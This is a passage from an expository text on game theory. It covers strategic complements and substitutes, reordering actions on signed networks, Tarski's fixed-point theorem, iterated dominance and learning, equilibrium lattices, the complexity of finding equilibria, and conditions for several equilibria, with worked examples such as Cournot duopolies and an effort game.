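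If there are two players and we reverse the order of only the second player's actions, measuring rest instead of effort, the first player's best effort falls as the second rests more. When t = 0, both players choosing 0, both choosing ½ and both choosing 1 are equilibria, because 3m² − 2m³ equals m at those values. Written as the first player's effort and the second's rest, these equilibria are (0, 1), (½, ½) and (1, 0), and none is higher than another.

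### Three players who are all substitutes

If a third identical firm joins the Cournot market, firm 1's best output is (9 − q₂ − q₃)/2. Suppose we describe firm 3 by the output it holds back, w₃ = 9 − q₃, which reverses the order of its actions. Firm 1's best output becomes (w₃ − q₂)/2, which rises with firm 3's action but still falls with firm 2's. If we reverse firm 2's order as well, firm 1's best output rises with both, but the actions of firms 2 and 3 are still substitutes for each other, because reversing both orders doesn't change how the two interact. Each firm's order is either reversed or not, so at least two of the three firms are treated alike, and their actions remain substitutes.

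The same reasoning gives a general test for whether reordering actions can make them all complements. The game can be drawn as a network, with a link from one player to another whenever the first player's action affects the second's best response. The link is positive for complements and negative for substitutes. Reversing the order of one player's actions flips the sign of every link to or from that player. Such reversals can make every link positive if and only if every loop of links, ignoring their direction, has an even number of negative ones.

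The condition is necessary because reversing the order of a player's actions flips the signs of both of that player's links in a loop, so the number of negative links stays odd or stays even. A loop with an odd number therefore always keeps at least one. The condition is also sufficient, because we can make every link positive by picking any starting player and reversing each player whose walk from the start crosses an odd number of negative links. The choice of walk doesn't matter, since two walks to the same player together form a loop, which has an even number of negative links. *Monotone and near-monotone network structure (part I)*, which applies this test to systems that change over time, adds that a connected network has at most two sets of players whose reversal works, and each set contains exactly the players missing from the other.

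Vanelli, Arditti and colleagues (2025), in *On Signed Network Games with Binary Actions*, prove an equivalent condition for games in which each player has two actions and the payoff is a sum of effects from individual neighbours. Reversing the order of some players' actions can turn such a game into one of complements exactly when the players can be split into two groups, with no negative links within a group and no positive links between groups. Matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ, does not meet this condition because the two links between the players have opposite signs. It has no equilibrium in pure strategies.

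### What bipartite networks guarantee

If every link is negative, a loop has an even number of negative links exactly when it has an even number of players. Networks without odd loops are called bipartite because their players divide into two sides with links only between the sides, as with buyers and sellers. Neary (2026), in *When are complements and substitutes dual?*, proves that a network game of substitutes with two actions per player can be relabelled as a game of complements if and only if the network is bipartite. Unlike Vanelli and colleagues, Neary does not assume that a player's payoff is the sum of separate payoffs from each neighbour. Neary also notes that reversing the order of actions works with more than two actions, provided that each player's actions can all be ranked in a single order from low to high.

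Neary's second theorem is that every two-action game of substitutes on a bipartite network has an equilibrium, while on any other network at least one such game has none. In the bipartite case, we can relabel the game as one of complements, find an equilibrium of that game, and undo the relabelling. For the other case, Neary constructs a game with no equilibrium. With three players in a circle, a low action gives a payoff of 0 and a high action gives the following payoffs.

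| Previous player | Other player | Payoff from high |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 1.5 |
| Low | High | 0.5 |
| High | Low | −0.5 |
| High | High | −1.5 |

The payoff from high falls when someone else switches to high, so the actions are substitutes. But each player's best response is the opposite of what the previous player does, and three players in a circle cannot all differ from the one before, so the game has no pure-strategy equilibrium. In a larger network, Neary puts this game on an odd loop, makes the effects of outsiders too small to matter, and gives everyone outside the loop a reason to choose low whatever the others do.

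A game with an odd loop can still have an equilibrium. If the high action pays 1.5 minus the number of other players who choose high, the same three players have three equilibria, and exactly two players choose high in each. The three Cournot firms also have an equilibrium, at 2.25 units each. An odd loop removes the guarantee of an equilibrium, but other arguments can sometimes prove that one exists, for instance when players affect one another only through a total.

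### Stocks and yearly purchases

Describing actions differently can change their order, as reversing them does. In the multi-year version of Milgrom and Roberts's arms race, each country commits to a plan in advance. We can describe the plan by how many weapons the country owns each year or by how many it buys each year. The two descriptions contain the same information, but the game is supermodular only when plans are described by weapons owned.

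The difference comes from how the parts of a country's own plan interact. Let B be the benefit from a lead in weapons and C the cost of buying them. Each extra weapon adds less to B and more to C than the one before. Let δ be the share of the stock that wears out in a year.

- When the plan lists stocks, the purchase in year t is x(t) − (1 − δ)x(t − 1). The cross-derivative of the cost term −C in the two stocks is (1 − δ)C″, which is at least zero. Owning more this year makes it cheaper to own more next year.
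- When the plan lists purchases, next year's stock is (1 − δ) times this year's purchases plus next year's. The cross-derivative of B in the two purchases is (1 − δ)B″, which is at most zero. A weapon bought this year makes one bought next year less useful.

Reversing the order of some purchases, so that a smaller purchase counts as a higher action, doesn't make all the actions complements. If we treat each year's purchase as a separate point in the network, a country's purchases in two different years have a negative link to each other, and each has a positive link to a purchase by the rival. These three links form a loop with one negative link.

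In the earlier example, a first weapon was worth 5 to a country whose rival had none and 7 to a country whose rival had one. Suppose the country wants exactly one weapon by the second year, and getting it a year early costs an extra 6. It waits if the rival is unarmed in the first year and buys early if the rival is armed. Facing an armed rival instead of an unarmed one therefore raises its stocks in the two years from (0, 1) to (1, 1), but changes its purchases from (0, 1) to (1, 0), which is neither higher nor lower. The same decision shows complementarity when the actions are stocks but not when they are purchases.

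### Equilibria that no one can put in order

Without a suitable relabelling, the equilibria of a game of substitutes are also unordered. Roy and Sabarwal (2007) prove in *On the (Non-)Lattice Structure of the Equilibrium Set* that if best responses strictly fall as others' actions rise, no two equilibria can be ranked from lower to higher.

To see this, let A and B be two different equilibria, and suppose that no player's action is lower in B than in A. Then some player does strictly more in B. Any other player faces higher actions in B than in A, so their best response must be strictly lower in B, which contradicts the assumption.

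A strict fall is required because a player can have several best responses. If players were indifferent between all their actions, every combination of actions would be an equilibrium, and many combinations are ranked. If each player always has only one best response, it is enough that the best response never rises.

The Cournot duopoly shows this if firm 1's first two units now cost 4 each and any further output costs 1 a unit, while firm 2 still pays 1 for every unit. The game then has two equilibria.

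| | Firm 1's output | Firm 2's output | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium A | 1 | 4 | 1 | 16 |
| Equilibrium B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |

In equilibrium A, firm 2 makes 4 units and firm 1 makes 1, earning 1. Firm 1's best output on the cheaper part of its cost schedule, 2.5 units, would earn only 0.25. In equilibrium B, both firms make 3 units. Firm 1 earns 3, and would earn at most 2.25 if it made fewer than two units. Firm 1 makes more in B and firm 2 makes less, so neither equilibrium is higher when actions are ordered by output. If we instead describe firm 2's action as 9 minus its output, A is (1, 5) and B is (3, 6), so B is higher. The theorem therefore applies to a particular order of the actions, and with two players, reversing one player's order can make the equilibria comparable.

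So when actions are single numbers, a game of substitutes has at most one symmetric equilibrium (one in which everyone takes the same action), because any two would be ranked. The effort game with t = 0 has three symmetric equilibria.

Roy and Sabarwal's result still holds when some of the interactions are complements. In one of their examples, two players can each finish a project alone and a third can only help. As the first two increase their effort, the third works more at first, then less once their effort is high. Reversing the order of a player's actions can't remove an effect whose sign changes this way. With suitable costs, Roy and Sabarwal compute three equilibria, in which the first two players each exert effort of about 0.906, 0.996 and 1, while the third player's effort falls from 0.747 to 0.695 to 0.694.

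When actions are strategic substitutes, players can be stuck in an equilibrium that is worse for everyone, even if the equilibria can't be ranked by their actions. Suppose Ann and Bo each earn 3 if Ann drives and Bo navigates, 1 if they swap, and nothing if they choose the same job. Driving by one makes driving less attractive to the other, and neither equilibrium has more driving by both people, but both prefer the first. The usual method of comparison, which infers that an equilibrium with higher actions is better when spillovers are positive, can't show this because neither equilibrium is higher.

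### Choosing the order after the fact

*A Characterization of Strategic Complementarities* (Echenique 2001; journal version 2004) finds that nearly all games can be made to look complementary if the analyst may choose how to order the actions, because every game with two or more equilibria has complementarity in some order.

To prove this, we can choose two equilibria and rank one below every other outcome and the other above every other outcome, leaving the remaining outcomes unranked against each other. An outcome here is a combination of actions, one for each player. Best responses rise in this order if, whenever one outcome is below another, the best responses to the first are below or equal to the best responses to the second. Every such comparison involves the lowest or the highest outcome. Players respond to the lowest outcome by repeating it, because it is an equilibrium, and nothing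 is below it. They also respond to the highest outcome by repeating it, and nothing is above it. Best responses therefore rise in this order.

This doesn't contradict the result for three players, because Echenique ranks whole outcomes, while a reversal changes the order of a single player's actions. When three players each want to choose high unless both others do, no reversals can make their actions complements. But their game has three equilibria, so it counts as complementary in Echenique's sense. His ranking of outcomes doesn't show whether any one player is doing more or less.

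Echenique has a different condition for games with one equilibrium. Suppose all players repeatedly and simultaneously switch to their best responses to the last outcome. When best responses are unique, an order that ranks every pair of outcomes and makes best responses rise with the outcome exists if and only if this process never returns to an outcome other than the equilibrium. The three Cournot firms fail this test. If each makes 2 units, each firm's best response is 2.5, and if each makes 2.5, it is 2. Whichever of these outcomes we call higher, the best response to it is the lower one. With two firms, the process settles at 3 units each.

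Milgrom and Roberts show that many kinds of learning lead to outcomes between the smallest and the largest equilibrium. In Echenique's order, those two equilibria are also the lowest and highest of all outcomes, so the prediction excludes nothing. Echenique concludes that complementarity alone has very little predictive power but is still useful together with the rest of a game's structure. He compares it to compactness in mathematics, a property that most spaces can be given and that is still a powerful tool.

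Vives and Vravosinos reply that if a natural order is part of the game's description, many games lack complementarity, including all those in which a best response rises over one range and falls over another. If the analyst may build the order after finding the equilibria, most games have complementarity, but Vives and Vravosinos consider this of little practical use.

In the duopoly with two equilibria, the order we fixed in advance leaves a narrower range of outputs between the equilibria than Echenique's order does. We reversed the order of firm 2's outputs based only on the signs in the payoffs, before finding any equilibrium. In that order, the pairs between the two equilibria are those where firm 1 makes 1 to 3 units and firm 2 makes 3 to 4, though each firm could make up to 9. Echenique's order for the same game has the same two equilibria at its ends, but every pair of outputs lies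 between them.

Changes in conditions also limit the choice of order. Suppose a change moves the equilibrium from E to E′, and that at some outcome the players' best response is E′ before the change and E after it. Echenique points out that no order can then both place E′ above E and have the change raise best responses everywhere, because at that outcome the change lowers the best response from E′ to E. An order chosen to fit one set of equilibria may therefore not explain how those equilibria move when conditions change.

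A prediction based on a natural order can also be wrong. If the members of a group worked less as the others worked more, their behaviour would contradict the effort game, and reordering the outcomes afterwards would not make the model correct.

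## Why do a largest and a smallest equilibrium exist?

When best responses rise with others' actions, the game has a largest and a smallest equilibrium. Every player does at least as much in the largest as in any other equilibrium, and at most as much in the smallest. The proof uses a theorem about fixed points that Alfred Tarski published in 1955. A fixed point of a function f is a point x at which f(x) = x. An equilibrium is a fixed point of the function that takes all players' actions and returns each player's best response, because in equilibrium every player is already best responding.

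### Tarski's theorem

Tarski's theorem applies to complete lattices, which are lattices where every set of points, not just every pair, has a lowest upper bound and a highest lower bound. The numbers from 0 to 1 form a complete lattice. If a function f maps a complete lattice into itself, and f(x) never falls when x rises, then f has a largest and a smallest fixed point.

In one dimension, the graph of f lies in a square with sides from 0 to 1, and the fixed points are where it meets the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The graph is on or above the diagonal at the left edge and on or below it at the right edge. It may jump up but never down, so it can jump from below the diagonal to above it, but it can get from above to below only by meeting it. The graph must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere.

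To prove this without the picture, consider all the points x with f(x) ≥ x. Zero is one of them, since f(0) ≥ 0. Let z be their least upper bound.

1. Each of these points x is at most z, so f(z) ≥ f(x) ≥ x. This makes f(z) an upper bound too, and since z is the lowest one, f(z) ≥ z.
2. Because f never falls, f(f(z)) ≥ f(z). So f(z) is itself one of these points, and therefore f(z) ≤ z.
3. Together, these give f(z) = z. Every fixed point satisfies f(x) ≥ x, so no fixed point is higher than z.

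Reversing the inequalities gives the smallest fixed point. The proof uses only the order and the existence of bounds, so it also works when x is a list of every player's actions.

If either condition fails, there may be no fixed point. On the numbers from 0 to 1, if f is 1 up to ½ and 0 above ½, it has no fixed point because it jumps down across the diagonal. On the numbers from 0 up to but not including 1, f(x) = (1 + x)/2 always rises, but it has no fixed point because the only solution to f(x) = x is 1, which is not in the set.

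### From best responses to equilibria

A player may have several best responses to the same actions, so the proof applies the fixed-point theorem to two functions. One gives each player's largest best response to a combination of actions, and the other gives each player's smallest. By Topkis's monotonicity theorem, neither function decreases when the actions increase.

Let z be the largest fixed point of the first function, f. It is an equilibrium, because each player's action in z is a best response to the others'. It is also the largest equilibrium. In any equilibrium x, no player's action is higher than that player's largest best response, so f(x) ≥ x. The fixed point z is at least as high as every x that satisfies this inequality. The second function gives the smallest equilibrium in the same way.

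The argument needs each player to have a largest and a smallest best response. Milgrom and Roberts guarantee this by assuming that each player's actions form a complete lattice, that payoffs have an upper limit, and that a limit of actions is never worse for the player than the actions approaching it. These conditions aren't enough without supermodularity. Suppose a player can choose any two positive numbers that sum to 1, or (0, 0), or (1, 1), and the payoff is the first number minus the second. The payoff can get arbitrarily close to 1 but never reaches it, because (1, 0) is not available, so the player has no best response. These actions form a complete lattice, but the payoff isn't supermodular, because two different actions near (1, 0) each give almost 1, while their join (1, 1) and meet (0, 0) each give 0.

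### Removing dominated actions

Milgrom and Roberts's Theorem 5 shows that the largest and smallest equilibria also limit what players might do outside equilibrium. One action strongly dominates another if it gives a higher payoff whatever the others do. A player who avoids dominated actions, and expects the others to avoid them too, can rule out further actions, and so on.

In the effort game with t = 0.05, a player's marginal payoff is 0.05 + 3m² − 2m³ − x. It is positive at any effort x below 0.05, whatever the others do, so an effort of 0.05 dominates anything lower. If nobody chooses less than 0.05, the others' average m is at least 0.05. The best response to an average of 0.05 is 0.0573, so 0.0573 now dominates anything lower. In each further round, the best response to the previous lower bound becomes the new lower bound.

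| Round | Lowest remaining effort | Highest remaining effort |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.0573 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.0595 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.0602 | 1 |
| Limit | 0.0606 | 1 |

If everyone starts at the highest action, 1, nothing changes, because the best response to everyone else choosing 1 is also 1. The limits reached from the lowest and highest starting points are the smallest and largest equilibria, respectively.

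The general proof follows the same steps.

1. Suppose the others' remaining actions lie between a low and a high combination, and let h be a player's largest best response to the high one. An action z above h is worse than h against the high combination. By increasing differences, the gain from moving up from h to z is no larger when the others do less, so z is worse than h against everything that remains. Therefore h dominates z. (If actions have several parts, the proof compares z with the meet of z and h, and also uses supermodularity.)
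2. By the same argument, the smallest best response to the low combination dominates everything below it.
3. Repeating this gives upper bounds that never rise and lower bounds that never fall, so both approach limits.
4. Each limit is an equilibrium. If some player had a better reply to the limit, then by continuity that reply would already have been better a few rounds before the limit. But each bound consists of best responses to the one before.
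5. No round removes an equilibrium action, because it is a best response to the others' equilibrium actions, which also remain. All equilibria therefore lie between the two limits.

The smallest and the largest equilibrium also bound the actions allowed by three other concepts that economists use to predict play. In a mixed equilibrium, players may randomize, and each uses only actions that are best responses to the others' probabilities. In a correlated equilibrium, players see private signals that may be related, and each player's action is a best response given their own signal and how the others act on theirs. An action is rationalizable if it is a best response to some belief in which the others play only rationalizable actions. All three concepts allow only best responses, and a dominated action is never a best response to any belief about the actions that remain.

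With t = 0.05, the bounds are 0.0606 and 1, and every effort between them is rationalizable. A player who is unsure about m should choose t plus the expected value of 3m² − 2m³. For example, an effort of 0.5 is best for someone who thinks the others will all choose 1 with probability 44% and all choose 0.0606 with probability 56%. With t = 0.2, the lower bound rises through 0.2, 0.304, 0.421, 0.583 and 0.823 to 1. Only an effort of 1 remains, so the players don't need to know in advance what the others will do.

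If a supermodular game has only one equilibrium, repeatedly removing dominated actions leaves only that equilibrium. In a symmetric game, a single symmetric equilibrium is enough, because players who start from the same highest or lowest action have the same bounds in every round. Milgrom and Roberts apply this result to the arms race over many years. If two countries own equal stocks, neither has a lead, so an extra weapon adds the same benefit every year. Only one level of purchases makes the cost of another weapon equal to the present value of that benefit. The symmetric equilibrium is therefore unique, and only one plan survives for each country, even though a plan covers infinitely many years.

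Balbus, Greinecker and colleagues (2025), in *Interim Correlated Rationalizability in Large Games*, prove a similar result for games with so many players that no single player affects the overall outcome. Players in these games have private beliefs about the state of the world and about one another's beliefs. Such a game has a unique equilibrium if and only if each player has just one rationalizable action for each belief they could hold.

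### What learning adds

Players who don't reason through these rounds may still reach the same bounds by experience. Milgrom and Roberts call a process adaptive if, for any past date, players' choices eventually fall within the range justified by the others' play since that date. An action is justified unless some other action would have done better against every combination of the others' actions within the range of that play. Suppose firm two charged 2 and firm three charged 5 in one period, and firm two charged 3 and firm three charged 4 in another. Firm one can then justify any price that is a best response to some belief in which firm two charges between 2 and 3 and firm three between 4 and 5.

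This covers players who best respond to the previous period's play, players who expect others to choose each action as often as they have in the past (fictitious play), and players who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Theorem 8 shows that all such processes end up between the smallest and the largest equilibrium, or arbitrarily close to that range. Once play stays within the bounds of one round, players eventually respond only to play within those bounds. Their choices then lie within the bounds of the next round, by the first two steps of the dominance proof. In the effort game with t = 0.05, all efforts eventually stay above 0.06, wherever the players begin. The theorem gives no estimate of how long this takes.

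Players who keep trying out random actions will sometimes leave the bounds, but the result still holds for the periods in which nobody experiments.

If a supermodular game has only one equilibrium, every adaptive process converges to it. This is not true of games in general, since Lloyd Shapley showed in 1964 that fictitious play can cycle forever. Players in a supermodular game with several equilibria can cycle too. Suppose two players in the effort game with t = 0.05 start at efforts of 0 and 1, and each best responds to the other's last effort. They move to 1 and 0.05, then to 0.0573 and 1, then to 1 and 0.0595. Each keeps alternating between an effort of 1 and one close to 0.06, so they never reach an equilibrium, although their efforts approach the range between the smallest and largest equilibria.

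### Why mixed equilibria are unstable

The joint task, in which both players get 0.4 if they both choose low and 0.6 if they both choose high, also has a mixed equilibrium in which each player chooses high with probability 0.4. Both actions then have an expected payoff of 0.24. Suppose each player believes the other will choose high with probability 0.41. High now gives 0.246 on average and low gives 0.236, so both choose high. After seeing this, each thinks high is even more likely, and their beliefs never return to 0.4. The initial error could easily arise by chance, because in the mixed equilibrium both players choose high 16% of the time.

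Echenique and Edlin (2004), in *Mixed equilibria are unstable in games of strategic complements*, prove that mixed equilibria are unstable in all games where the gain from a higher action strictly rises with others' actions. They assume that players best respond to their current beliefs and do not lower their expectations after seeing others take actions at least as high as any they thought possible. Fictitious play and Bayesian updating both satisfy the second assumption. In a mixed equilibrium, players are indifferent between several actions, so we can raise their beliefs slightly by giving more weight to the others' highest best responses. Since complementarity is strict, every best response to the new beliefs is at least as high as the highest best response to the old ones. The players then observe actions at least as high as any they expected, so their beliefs do not return to the equilibrium.

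Vives and Vravosinos note that the result requires at least two players to randomize. If only one does, the others may not change their actions when their beliefs rise slightly, so the randomizing player stays indifferent.

Economists who study these games usually ignore mixed equilibria. Including them doesn't change the largest and smallest equilibria. Echenique (2003), in *Mixed equilibria in games of strategic complementarities*, shows that when each action is a single number, the set of all equilibria, including the mixed ones, is a complete lattice, and no player randomizes in its largest and smallest members. This approach doesn't extend to actions with several parts.

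### The lattice of equilibria

Vives and Zhou showed that the equilibria in which no player randomizes also form a complete lattice, even when actions have several parts. For any two equilibria, there is a smallest equilibrium above both and a largest one below both. These need not be the join and the meet of the two equilibria in the set of all action profiles.

For example, suppose five people are deciding whether to join a messaging service. Ann and Bo each want to join only if the other does, and so do Cal and Dee. Eve wants to join only if at least three others do. There are four equilibria, in which the members are

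- nobody
- Ann and Bo
- Cal and Dee
- all five.

The join of the second and third has four members, Ann, Bo, Cal and Dee. It isn't an equilibrium, because Eve now wants to become a member. The smallest equilibrium above both includes all five.

We can find the smallest equilibrium above two given equilibria by starting from their join, the lowest set of actions at least as high as both, and letting players respond. At the join, each player faces actions at least as high as in either equilibrium, so no player wants to do less. Actions therefore never fall, and the process ends at an equilibrium. Any other equilibrium above the original two is also above every step along the way, so the one we reach is the smallest. This argument assumes unique best responses, and Zhou's 1994 proof covers the general case.

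In a game with strategic complementarity and two players whose actions are single numbers, the higher of each player's actions in any two equilibria together form an equilibrium, as Echenique proved in 2003. Suppose player 1 does more in one equilibrium and player 2 does more in the other. Player 1's higher action is a best response to player 2's lower one. By the strong set order, it is still a best response when player 2 moves to the higher action. The same argument applies to player 2, so the two higher actions are an equilibrium.

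### Which equilibria can players reach?

The largest and smallest equilibria bound where play can end from any starting point, but the bounds for a particular starting point may be narrower. Olszewski (2021), in *On sequences of iterations of increasing and continuous mappings on complete lattices*, finds the tightest bounds that equilibria can provide when all players repeatedly best respond at the same time. In one example, two players choose efforts between 0 and 1, and each gets the smaller effort minus a cost of c per unit of their own, where c is between 0 and 1. Each player's best response is to match the other, so every pair of equal efforts is an equilibrium, and the general bounds of 0 and 1 rule nothing out. But players who start at 0.2 and 0.8 swap efforts every period, so Olszewski's bounds for them are 0.2 and 0.8.

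In a November 2026 paper on the lattice of equilibria, Neary studies players who revise their actions one at a time, in any order, mainly in games with two actions and unique best responses. To find the lowest equilibrium they can reach, we first let players only lower their actions until nobody wants to lower theirs further, and then let them only raise them. Letting them raise first and then lower gives the highest equilibrium they can reach.

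Suppose Ann, Bo and Cal are members of the messaging service. If players may only leave, Cal leaves because Dee isn't a member. Ann and Bo stay, and nobody else then wants to join. If players may only join, Dee joins because Cal is a member, and Eve joins because there are at least three members. Nobody then wants to leave. Play must therefore end with Ann and Bo as members if Cal revises before Dee, or with all five if Dee revises first.

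Both ends of the range are always reachable, but an equilibrium between them may not be. Neary gives a six-player example in which one player has to switch to the lower action before another will. The equilibrium requires the first player to then switch back, but that player never has a reason to. Neary also proves that the range can only narrow as players revise, even if several revise at once. With n players, the range can change at most n times, so it eventually settles even if the actions keep cycling.

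### How hard is it to find an equilibrium?

The simplest way to find an equilibrium is to start with everyone at the lowest action and repeatedly take best responses. Suppose there are d actions, counting each part of each player's action separately, and each can take N levels. Etessami, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019) point out in *Tarski's Theorem, Supermodular Games, and the Complexity of Equilibria* that every step raises at least one action by a level, so the process reaches the smallest equilibrium after at most d(N − 1) steps. With two actions and a million levels each, this could take almost two million steps.

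If any equilibrium will do, there are faster methods. With one action, we can evaluate the function at the middle level. If the value is higher than that level, there must be a fixed point above it, and if the value is lower, there must be one below. Halving the range each time takes about log₂ N evaluations, or 20 for a million levels. With two actions, we fix the second at its middle level, find a matching level for the first by halving, and then check whether the second should go up or down. This takes about 20 × 20 = 400 evaluations. With d actions, the method needs on the order of (log₂ N)^d evaluations.

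Finding the smallest or largest equilibrium can be much harder than finding just one equilibrium. Suppose f(x) is either x or x + 1 at each level below the top, and the top level is a fixed point. This function never falls as x rises, but its value at one level gives no information about its values at lower levels, so an algorithm may have to check all the lower levels to find the smallest fixed point. Etessami and colleagues prove that finding the smallest or largest equilibrium of a supermodular game is NP-hard, so no fast algorithm works in all cases unless P = NP.

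They also show that finding any equilibrium of a supermodular game is essentially as hard as finding any fixed point in Tarski's theorem. With two or more actions, this takes at least on the order of (log N)² evaluations, even for randomized algorithms. Later work has narrowed the gap between this lower bound and (log N)^d. *The Mystery Deepens* (Chen, Li and Yannakakis, 2026) gives a method for four actions that needs only about (log N)² evaluations. *Tarski Fixed Points in Quasi-FPT Queries* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) then showed that, for any number of actions d, the power of log N grows only with the logarithm of d. The table gives this power for small games.

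| Number of actions | Power of log N |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 to 4 | 2 |
| 5 | between 2 and 3 |
| 6 to 10 | 3 |

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) prove in *Bootstrapping Classical and Quantum Query Lower Bounds for Finding Tarski Fixed Points* that with eight to ten actions the power is 3 even for quantum computers. However, the new method's bound also includes a factor of 5^d, which is almost ten million for ten actions. The bound is therefore a better guide to how the work grows with the number of levels than to the total amount of work.

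These results apply to algorithms that can only evaluate the function. Batziou, Hollender and colleagues (2026), in *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail*, show that if certain standard assumptions in cryptography are true, no algorithm can find a fixed point in polynomial time, even if it can also examine how the function works. The AI model ChatGPT 6-Astra found a complicated first version of the main argument, which Batziou and colleagues then simplified and extended.

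These results cover the worst case, and many games are easier. If all the players are identical, as in the effort game, a symmetric equilibrium is a fixed point of a function of one number, so repeatedly halving the search range finds such an equilibrium quickly. Etessami and colleagues show that about log N steps are also enough with two players if one player's action is a single number.

When economists need all the equilibria, they can use the algorithm in Echenique (2007), *Finding all equilibria in games of strategic complements*. It starts from the smallest equilibrium, forces one player to choose a higher action, and lets the others raise theirs in response. In the messaging example, it starts with no members. If we make Ann join, Bo joins too and Ann now wants to stay, so Ann and Bo both being members is an equilibrium. If we make Eve join, nobody follows and she would rather leave,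 so Eve being the only member is not an equilibrium. The algorithm repeats these steps from each outcome it finds. It can't skip an equilibrium, because any equilibrium that includes Ann must also include everyone who joins in response to her.

The number of equilibria can be very large. If 40 people form 20 separate pairs like Ann and Bo, each pair can be in or out, so there are 2²⁰ equilibria, more than a million. Finding the smallest takes at most 40 changes of action starting with everyone out, and finding the largest takes at most 40 starting with everyone in.

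## When is there more than one equilibrium?

The game has only one equilibrium when the largest and smallest equilibria coincide. Whether they do depends on how strongly players respond to one another. If each player raises effort by only half as much as the others do, a general rise in effort leads to smaller and smaller further increases, but if each raises it by more than the others do, each increase leads to a larger one.

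### The one-for-one condition

Cooper and John study a game with identical players and look for symmetric equilibria. Write r(e) for a player's best response when everyone else chooses e. A symmetric equilibrium is a level e at which r(e) = e, where the graph of r meets the diagonal. Their first proposition is that a game can have several symmetric equilibria only if it has strategic complementarity somewhere.

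To prove it, suppose that a and b are both symmetric equilibria and b is higher.

1. By definition, r(a) = a and r(b) = b.
2. So when the others move from a to b, the best response also rises by b − a.
3. Over this range the best response rises by one unit, on average, for each unit that the others move. Somewhere in the range it must therefore rise at least one for one.

The slope of the best response is −V₁₂/V₁₁, which is positive only where V₁₂ > 0, Cooper and John's condition for strategic complementarity. But the proof requires a slope of at least 1 somewhere, which means V₁₂ must be at least as large as −V₁₁ there. At such a point, a small increase by everyone else raises a player's marginal payoff by at least as much as an equal increase in the player's own action lowers it.

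Even a steep best response doesn't guarantee several equilibria. In the effort game with t = 0.1, the best response rises more than one for one whenever the others' average is between about 0.21 and 0.79. But it stays above the diagonal at every average below 1, so the only equilibrium is 1.

A slope above 1 *at* an equilibrium is sufficient for there to be more than one. Suppose actions run from 0 to 1, r is continuous, and its slope is above 1 at an equilibrium strictly between 0 and 1. Then the graph of r is below the diagonal just to the left of that equilibrium and above the diagonal just to the right. Since the graph can't be below the diagonal at 0 or above it at 1, it must meet the diagonal again on each side, so there are at least three equilibria.

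The number of symmetric equilibria is usually odd. A graph that starts above the diagonal and ends below it must cross the diagonal an odd number of times, unless it touches the diagonal without crossing. Hefti (2017), in *Equilibria in symmetric games*, proves a version of this for actions with several parts.

### Counting equilibria in the effort game

When t = 0, a symmetric equilibrium of the effort game solves x = 3x² − 2x³, which we can rewrite as

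x(1 − x)(1 − 2x) = 0.

The solutions are 0, ½ and 1. The slope of the best response, 6x(1 − x), is 0 at the two outer equilibria and 1.5 at the middle one.

When t is positive, an effort of 1 is still an equilibrium, because the best response to 1 would be 1 + t if players could go that high. Any other equilibrium effort x solves x(1 − x)(1 − 2x) = t. The left side is 0 at x = 0, rises to a peak of √3/18 (about 0.096) at x = ½ − √3/6 (about 0.211), falls back to 0 at x = ½, and is negative between ½ and 1. At the peak, the slope of the best response is 1. So there are two more equilibria if t is below √3/18, and no others if t is above it.

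| Private benefit t | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0.5, 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.061, 0.395, 1 |
| 0.09 | 0.153, 0.274, 1 |
| √3/18 ≈ 0.096 | 0.211, 1 |
| 0.1 | 1 |

As t rises, the lower two equilibria approach each other, merge at 0.211 and disappear, so a small change in t can cause a large jump in effort.

The table lists every equilibrium, because the effort game has no asymmetric ones. If one player worked harder than another, the harder worker would face a lower average effort from the rest of the group. Their best response would then be no higher than the other player's, contradicting the assumption that they work harder.

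Now suppose we multiply the term 3m² − 2m³ by a number k, which measures the strength of the complementarity. The slope of the best response becomes 6km(1 − m), which is at most 1.5k. When k = 0.6, the slope never exceeds 0.9, so there is one equilibrium for every value of t.

| Strength k | Equilibria when t = 0 | Equilibria when t = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0.5, 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.146, 0.5, 0.854 |
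| 0.6 | 0 | 0.126 |

Stronger complementarity doesn't always mean more equilibria. When t = 0.1, reducing k from 1 to 0.8 increases the number of equilibria from one to three. When k = 1, the complementarity is strong enough to move all players to the highest effort from any starting point. When k = 0.8, it is strong enough to keep players at a high effort once they are there, but not to move them up from a low one.

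### Several equilibria without complementarity

Cooper and John's proposition applies only to symmetric equilibria. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or stay on course. Suppose both get 0 if both swerve and −10 if both stay. If only one stays, that driver gets 1 and the other gets −1. Staying instead of swerving gains a driver 1 if the other swerves but loses 9 if the other stays, so the drivers' choices are strategic substitutes. The game still has two equilibria, and in each one driver stays and the other swerves.

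In a two-player game where each player always has a single best response, the proof extends to equilibria of any kind. If player 1's action changes by d₁ between two equilibria and player 2's changes by d₂, the average slope of player 1's best response is d₁/d₂ and player 2's is d₂/d₁, so the product of the average slopes is 1. Therefore, if the product of the two players' slopes is always between −1 and 1, there can be only one equilibrium, whether the actions are complements or substitutes.

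In the ordinary Cournot duopoly, both best responses have slope −½ and the product of the slopes is ¼, so the equilibrium is unique. The duopoly in which firm 1's first two units cost more had two equilibria. From one equilibrium to the other, firm 2's output fell from 4 to 3 and firm 1's rose from 1 to 3, so the average slopes were −2 for firm 1 and −½ for firm 2. Firm 1 can respond that strongly because its best output jumps when it becomes worthwhile to produce enough to reach the cheaper units.

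If a symmetric two-player game has an equilibrium in which one player chooses a and the other chooses a different action b, swapping the players gives another equilibrium. The best response to a is b and the best response to b is a, so the best-response function has an average slope of −1 between a and b. Hefti uses this to show that a symmetric game with one-dimensional actions has no asymmetric equilibria if the slope with respect to any one opponent's action always stays above −1. A symmetric game therefore needs a slope of at least 1 somewhere to have several symmetric equilibria, and a slope of −1 or less somewhere to have asymmetric ones. The effort game can have several symmetric equilibria but no asymmetric ones, while Chicken can have asymmetric equilibria but not several symmetric ones.

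If we reverse which of one driver's two actions counts as higher, Chicken becomes a game of complements. The claim that several equilibria require complementarity is therefore informative only if we fix the order of each player's actions beforehand.

### When is the equilibrium unique?

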